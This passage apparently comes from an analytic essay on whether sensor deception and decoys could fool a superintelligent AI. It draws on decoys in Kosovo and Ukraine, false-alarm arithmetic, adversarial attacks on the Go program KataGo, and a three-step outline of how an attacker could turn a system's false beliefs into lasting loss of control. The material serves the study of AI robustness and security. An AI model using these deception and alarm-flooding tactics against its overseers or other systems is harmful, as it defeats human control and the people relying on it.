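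Prior knowledge, such as a spy's report of how many decoys the army bought, can change the starting odds that a launcher is real. New measurements can also help. Suppose a thermal camera detects engine heat in 90 per cent of real launchers and 30 per cent of decoys. Detecting heat triples the odds, which raises the chance that the launcher is real from 25 to 50 per cent. Three more independent signs of the same strength would raise it to 96 per cent.

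Greater intelligence helps a defender notice signs of deception and think of measurements that would reveal it, but it can't detect a deception from readings that would be the same without it. Lin, following Geist, adds that a defender with unreliable data needs a theory of which data to ignore. Any data used to form that theory may be unreliable too. Geist and Blumenthal wrote earlier that wrong assumptions in the software that combines sensor data would mislead even a superintelligent AI. This is true of any single conclusion, but a superintelligent system might also notice sooner than a less intelligent one that its predictions were failing, and change its assumptions.

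More data also takes longer to process, for example when a system searches for false sensors. But Lin points out that the worst cases may be rare on a real battlefield.

### The cost of suspicion

If a defender tried to avoid deception by doubting everything, most of its doubts would be mistaken. Suppose a machine checks its sensors ten times a second, and one in a million checks of untampered data raises a false alarm. At 864,000 checks a day, the machine would raise about 0.86 false alarms a day, and a fleet of 10,000 would raise about 8,600.

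If a person needs five minutes to investigate each alarm, investigating the fleet's alarms takes about 720 hours a day, which requires 90 people on eight-hour shifts. If one real attack happens each day and the checks detect it, only about one alarm in 8,600 is genuine, so the staff would soon learn to dismiss alarms.

The defender can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm limit. If the noise follows a bell curve and only high readings raise an alarm, a limit of about 4.75 standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of one in a million. A limit of 6 would reduce the rate to one in a billion, or about nine false alarms a day across the fleet. But the attacker could then hide an error about a quarter larger. Real sensors also produce extreme readings more often than a bell curve predicts, so the limit might have to be even higher.

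Intelligence helps the defender here. A better model explains more of the ordinary variation in the readings, and if it halves the unexplained noise, the defender can halve the alarm limit without causing more false alarms. Software can also investigate most alarms without a person. The deceiver can respond by causing alarms on purpose until the defender raises the limit, ignores the alarms or keeps stopping the machines.

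### Decoys in Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop Serbian forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. The Serbian forces hid their tanks and set out decoys. Both sides had reasons to distort the results, and the published counts of Serbian losses differ widely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) compares them:

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
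|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The counts partly measure different things. In Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament, a minister says that NATO's 93 were vehicles it had destroyed or damaged. NATO had physical evidence that 26 were destroyed, including 14 tanks. The count of 14 tanks matches *Newsweek*'s figure, which came from a draft field survey, and is close to the Serbian claim of 13. The dispute is over the other 67 vehicles, for which NATO had no wrecks.

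Rebecca Grant, who had been a consultant to the US Air Force on the campaign, defends NATO's count in *True Blue*. She writes that the Serbs removed damaged tanks on about a hundred heavy transporters before the survey team started work. NATO also accepted a pilot's claim only if another source supported it, and about half the claims failed this test. But a letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the survey team's view that pilots had probably misidentified some of the vehicles they hit. A reporter who drove 400 miles through heavily bombed areas for The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* saw a few damaged trucks and a destroyed jeep. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations listed only nine fewer battle tanks in 2000 than in 1999, though its army could have repaired damaged ones by then. There is good evidence for about 14 destroyed tanks but only weak evidence for much heavier losses.

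NATO found that 25 of its 1,102 confirmed strikes (2.3 per cent) had hit decoys. That figure is probably too low, because the evidence used to confirm a strike could be video from the aircraft's own cockpit, and a decoy that fooled the pilot might look just as convincing on video.

Haun (2019) explains in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that a pilot who bombs a decoy has not necessarily made a mistake. Haun flew ground-attack aircraft over Kosovo, staying above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. From that height, he struggled to tell decoys from real targets, so pilots often struck whatever they found. If destroying a real tank is worth ten bombs, dropping one makes sense whenever the chance that the target is real exceeds 10 per cent. Decoys do much more harm to an army that is short of weapons.

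Haun also describes an error that involved no decoy. On 12 May 1999 he attacked a barn. Intelligence reports placed Serbian tanks in the area, and muddy tracks led to the barn from earth banks like those that protect tanks. These signs were accurate, but when he visited the farm in 2010, the family told him that the tanks had left the day before the attack and that the bombs had killed their sheep. From the air, the barn looked the same as it would have with tanks inside. A more intelligent pilot could not have seen through the roof, but he might have asked for newer information before attacking.

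### Decoys in Ukraine since 2022

Modern drones get much closer to their targets than the pilots over Kosovo did, but decoys can still fool them. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher. The Washington Post reported that Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. That number is uncertain because the official spoke anonymously and had a reason to exaggerate.

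A more recent case shows that better analysis would sometimes help. In January 2026 a Russian drone unit hit what seemed to be an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield. Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje* reports that the drone's video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and that even the unit admitted it had hit a fake. The video contained enough detail to tell the decoy from a real aircraft, and more capable software might have noticed the difference, which the operators missed or had too little time to act on.

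Makers of decoys are trying to remove such differences. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) describes Chinese inflatable decoys that Russia uses, including aircraft that cost a few hundred dollars. The makers advertise that some models imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, but advertisements are poor evidence that the models succeed. A decoy can be useful even if it eventually fails. Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence institute, says that decoys are much easier to make than real weapons, so an army can produce them in large numbers. Ukraine then has to use intelligence resources to check every target.

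Some decoys may already be meant to fool AI. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, a Ukrainian report from November 2026, describes uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks. They are probably there to attract drones that identify targets by themselves. UNN adds that there is no reliable data on whether this works.

Deception can also target sensors that intercept messages. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. An interceptor could record such a call accurately.

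In both wars, hiding and decoys worked best when the other side had to decide quickly or from far away. Armies found many of their mistakes later, when they could examine a wreck or study a video. The people on each side were roughly equal in intelligence, so these wars are only indirect evidence about a superintelligent defender.

### Could a superintelligent system make itself unhackable?

The claim that a system is unhackable may mean that no input can make it run an attacker's code. This is plausible for a superintelligent system, since people have already proved strong properties of small programs such as seL4. A much stronger claim is that no input can cause it to do serious harm. Let $X(y)$ be the set of states that could have produced the readings $y$, and let $U(x)$ be the set of actions that are acceptable in state $x$. The stronger claim requires that for every possible $y$,

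$$\bigcap_{x \in X(y)} U(x) \neq \varnothing$$

At least one action has to be acceptable in every state that fits the readings. If a tank's readings fit any level between 2 and 2.5 metres and its walls are 3 metres high, the controller can stop the inflow without knowing the exact level. A car on a busy road may have no action that is acceptable in every state that fits its readings.

A superintelligent defender could add sensors to narrow down the possible states of its surroundings. It could also redesign those surroundings, with higher tank walls or slower vehicles, so that more actions are safe. Greater intelligence would therefore make the defender much harder to exploit. To be impossible to exploit, it would need to have an action that is safe in every state its sensors can't rule out, everywhere it acts, including in places it does not control.

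*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a more modest standard. It counts the problem of attacks on AI as solved if attackers can't in practice exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. The problem could still count as solved if an attacker diverted most of a system's resources for a while, as long as this did no permanent harm and the attacker eventually ran out of new methods. The essay gives a 20 per cent chance that people will reach this standard before AI transforms the world, 45 per cent that they will reach it afterwards, and 35 per cent that they never will. These figures are the writers' own judgement.

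The essay's evidence for the defender's side is the history of cryptography. Code-breakers defeated most ciphers for centuries, and in 1999 they broke the 1975 Data Encryption Standard. Its successor, adopted in 2001, still seems secure in practice. But a tank or a road has no secret key, so the comparison supports the claim about running an attacker's code much better than the claim about deception.

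The essay's evidence for the attacker's side is a 2022 attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers trained another program that beat it in 97 per cent of games, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. An improved attack won 76 per cent of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. In 2024 researchers tested three kinds of defence, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

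These attacks show that a system can be superhuman on average and still have serious weaknesses. KataGo misjudged positions even though it always had accurate information about the whole board. Better reasoning could correct that kind of mistake, but it could not distinguish two states of the world that produce the same sensor readings.

### Brief deceptions and lasting ones

A false picture of one road for ten seconds may be enough to cause a crash. Deceiving a superintelligent system about a whole industrial base for a year would be far harder. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance per day of discovering the deception, independently of the others. The chance that nobody discovers it at $n$ sites over $t$ days is

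$$0.99^{\,nt}$$

Suppose an attacker needs a separate lie at every site, and each lie has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each day. The 1 per cent is an invented figure. For one site, the chance of avoiding discovery is about 90 per cent after ten days but less than 3 per cent after a year. For 100 sites, the chance that no lie is discovered is about one in 23,000 after ten days. A shared source of false data, such as one satellite-time signal or one maintenance database, would make the attacker's task much easier.

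Physical stocks also make a long deception harder. Suppose a steelworks produces 1,000 tonnes a day and its sensors overstate this by 1 per cent. After 100 days, the records include 1,000 tonnes of steel that do not exist. The attacker then has to falsify the warehouse count, and customers will complain when their steel fails to arrive.

Discovering a deception doesn't undo the damage it has already caused. To turn a system's false beliefs into a lasting loss of control, an attacker would have to do three things:

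1. Cause damage that outlasts the false belief, for example by wrecking equipment that takes years to replace or by tricking the system into handing over weapons or secret keys.
2. Stop the system from recovering, for example by destroying its spare parts, its backups and the factories that could replace them.
3. Keep enough power of his own to hold what he has gained once the system learns the truth.

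The attacks on industry described earlier did not achieve this. Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges, and the people of Lviv had their heating back within about two days. In Kosovo, Serbian forces saved most of their tanks by hiding them, but Serbia still withdrew, which Haun attributes mainly to the threat to its economy and government, and to Russian diplomacy.

With the Normandy landings of 1944, by contrast, the Allies turned a temporary deception into a lasting gain. As El Español recounts, they used inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade Germany that the invasion would come at Calais. The Germans could not reverse their mistake when they discovered it, because an Allied army had already landed. The deception worked as part of an invasion and would not have captured any territory on its own.

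Applying this to a superintelligent defender is conjecture. If the defender controlled many factories and could repair them, a deceiver would probably need great physical power or an AI of similar ability to do lasting harm. The defender would be much more vulnerable while it depended on one data centre or a few chip factories, because a single mistaken decision could destroy its ability to recover.

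Some decisions are irreversible even on a small scale, such as launching nuclear weapons in response to a false warning. A deception would need to last only a few minutes to trigger such a launch. A defender could refuse to launch until it had checked the warning by other means, but if the attack were real, it might lose the weapons it needed to respond while it was checking.
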